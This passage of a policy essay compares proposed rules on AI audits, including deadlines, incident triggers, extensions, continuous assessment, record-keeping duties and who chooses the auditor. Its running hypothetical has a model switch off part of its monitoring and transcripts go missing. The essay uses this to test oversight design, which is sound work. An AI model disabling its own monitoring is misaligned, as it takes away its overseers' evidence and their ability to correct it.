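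An audit deadline can also run from an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government direct accredited verifiers to examine a developer when there was cause. Developers would also file disclosures about the automation of their AI research every quarter and after any material change. Suppose a model switched off part of its monitoring on 14 August 2028 and an auditor arrived within 30 days. The auditor could save that day's transcripts, which the software wouldn't delete until 12 November. If the report were due 90 days after the auditor arrived, the public would read it by 11 January 2029.

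This works only if the developer recognises the event as an incident and reports it. If the developer decides the event is not an incident, the deadline period never begins. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's reporting duty depends on a single definition of uncertain scope. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health site. LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason.

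A fixed deadline can also allow extensions, as long as the auditor tells the public. An auditor with a deadline of 31 March 2029 might learn that a contractor could have copies of missing transcripts. On 31 March it could post a notice explaining which transcripts were missing and where it was looking, then take another 90 days. The public would read the conclusion by 29 July. US public companies can similarly get 15 more days to file an annual report if they explain why they are late. Extra time is worthwhile only when there is still evidence to find, as there was for the auditors who spent two years on the Marine Corps's accounts. To keep extensions from becoming routine, a law could allow just one and require the auditor, rather than the developer, to request it.

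Under continuous assessment, the outside team would already be working when the developer changed its storage system. An IVO that last reported on 1 April 2028 would owe its next report by 1 October. If the IVO noticed the setting in July and the developer fixed it, no transcripts would disappear. The public could read about the mistake by 31 October, nine months earlier than under the Illinois timetable. The bill would also give an IVO 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

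California may move in this direction. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November call for independent verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law. Continuous verification would require more assessors, and few people are qualified. Assessors who spend every day with a company's staff may also start to see problems as the company does.

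Lawmakers could also leave the audit date alone and require developers to start keeping records earlier. This would address Germer's objection that oversight starts too late when nobody has kept records from the time. If, from 1 January 2028, developers had to keep transcripts until an auditor had signed the report covering them, the 90-day setting would be illegal. The public would still wait until 30 July 2029, but it would learn whether staff had reviewed the alerts on time. If the developer deleted the transcripts anyway, the state could punish the deletion without having to prove what they contained. California already requires registered AI auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. That duty covers audits of compliance with California law and applies to the auditor, so it doesn't protect logs lost before the audit.

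| Timetable | When the public hears | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, with the auditor hired on 31 December | 30 July 2029 | Three months of transcripts are missing |
| Delivery deadline of 90 days | 30 April 2029 | The same, after a shorter search for copies |
| Preliminary and final reports | 30 January and 30 July 2029 | The gap, then the auditor's conclusion |
| Clock starts with the training run | 29 April 2029 | A conclusion based on all the transcripts |
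| Clock starts with an incident | 11 January 2029 | What happened around 14 August; nothing if nobody reports the incident |
| Extension with public notice | 31 March and 29 July 2029 | The gap and the reason for the delay, then the conclusion |
| Continuous assessment | 31 October 2028 | The developer nearly lost the transcripts and fixed the fault |
| Earlier record-keeping duty | 30 July 2029 | A conclusion based on all the transcripts |

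The delivery deadline, the two reports and the extension change when the public hears about the loss of transcripts but can't undo it. To save every transcript, an auditor or a legal duty to keep records has to be in place before 29 September. The legal duty wouldn't require anyone to find an auditor sooner, and lawmakers could combine it with a preliminary report with little extra burden.

### Who should choose the auditor, and what should follow a bad report

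Much of the policy debate is about who controls the audit rather than when it is due. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an author from Fathom calls the state transparency laws progress but argues that the public still relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. The author supports an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Fathom favours licensed IVOs and says it developed the IVO model, so it is defending its own idea. On deadlines, the bill lets IVOs set their own pace within the six-month limit.

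The Cato Institute prefers the White House accord's approach, in which developers choose their own auditors and the government doesn't license them. It argues that this flexibility avoids the usual problems of government licensing. But a developer could then look for an auditor willing to meet a tight deadline by checking less. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor registry, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation would go furthest to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors. In the last phase of its plan, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk. A developer couldn't replace a strict verifier with a lenient one, but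 the plan would depend on how well the government chose.

Some developers also support outside audits. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Developers that backed the Illinois Act accepted a yearly audit, though one with no delivery date and modest fines. Their support is a reason to examine which duties they would find expensive, though it doesn't make the rules weak. A September paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that the industry could capture its overseers and that rules could become "regulatory moats" that protect established companies from new rivals. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules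 for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only a handful of companies. That should spare most small competitors.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step. They want California to use what companies disclose to write better rules later, and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

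This approach depends on learning from the first laws, which will be difficult. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only Illinois adds a compulsory outside audit. But many of the same companies fall under all three laws, so comparing the states will reveal little about what the audit achieves.

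Critics who fear a box-ticking exercise doubt that better dates would help much if the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about how a model behaves outside the settings in which evaluators tested it. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every promised test on time even if none of the tests predicts how the model will behave after release.

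Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for certified outside auditors and serious civil and criminal penalties for material non-compliance. Heavier penalties would encourage developers to follow their frameworks but also to avoid creating evidence of a breach, so they would work better alongside a duty to keep records.

Bogen worries instead about what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. Broadband Breakfast reports that in September she told The Deep View, a technology newsletter, that outside testing must be combined with other measures to change how companies behave. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to respond to an IVO's recommendations within 14 days. It sets no deadline for finishing the repairs, though later regulations could add one. In the transcript example, the developer might publish on time, promise a new storage policy and still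 be deleting transcripts when the next auditor arrived.
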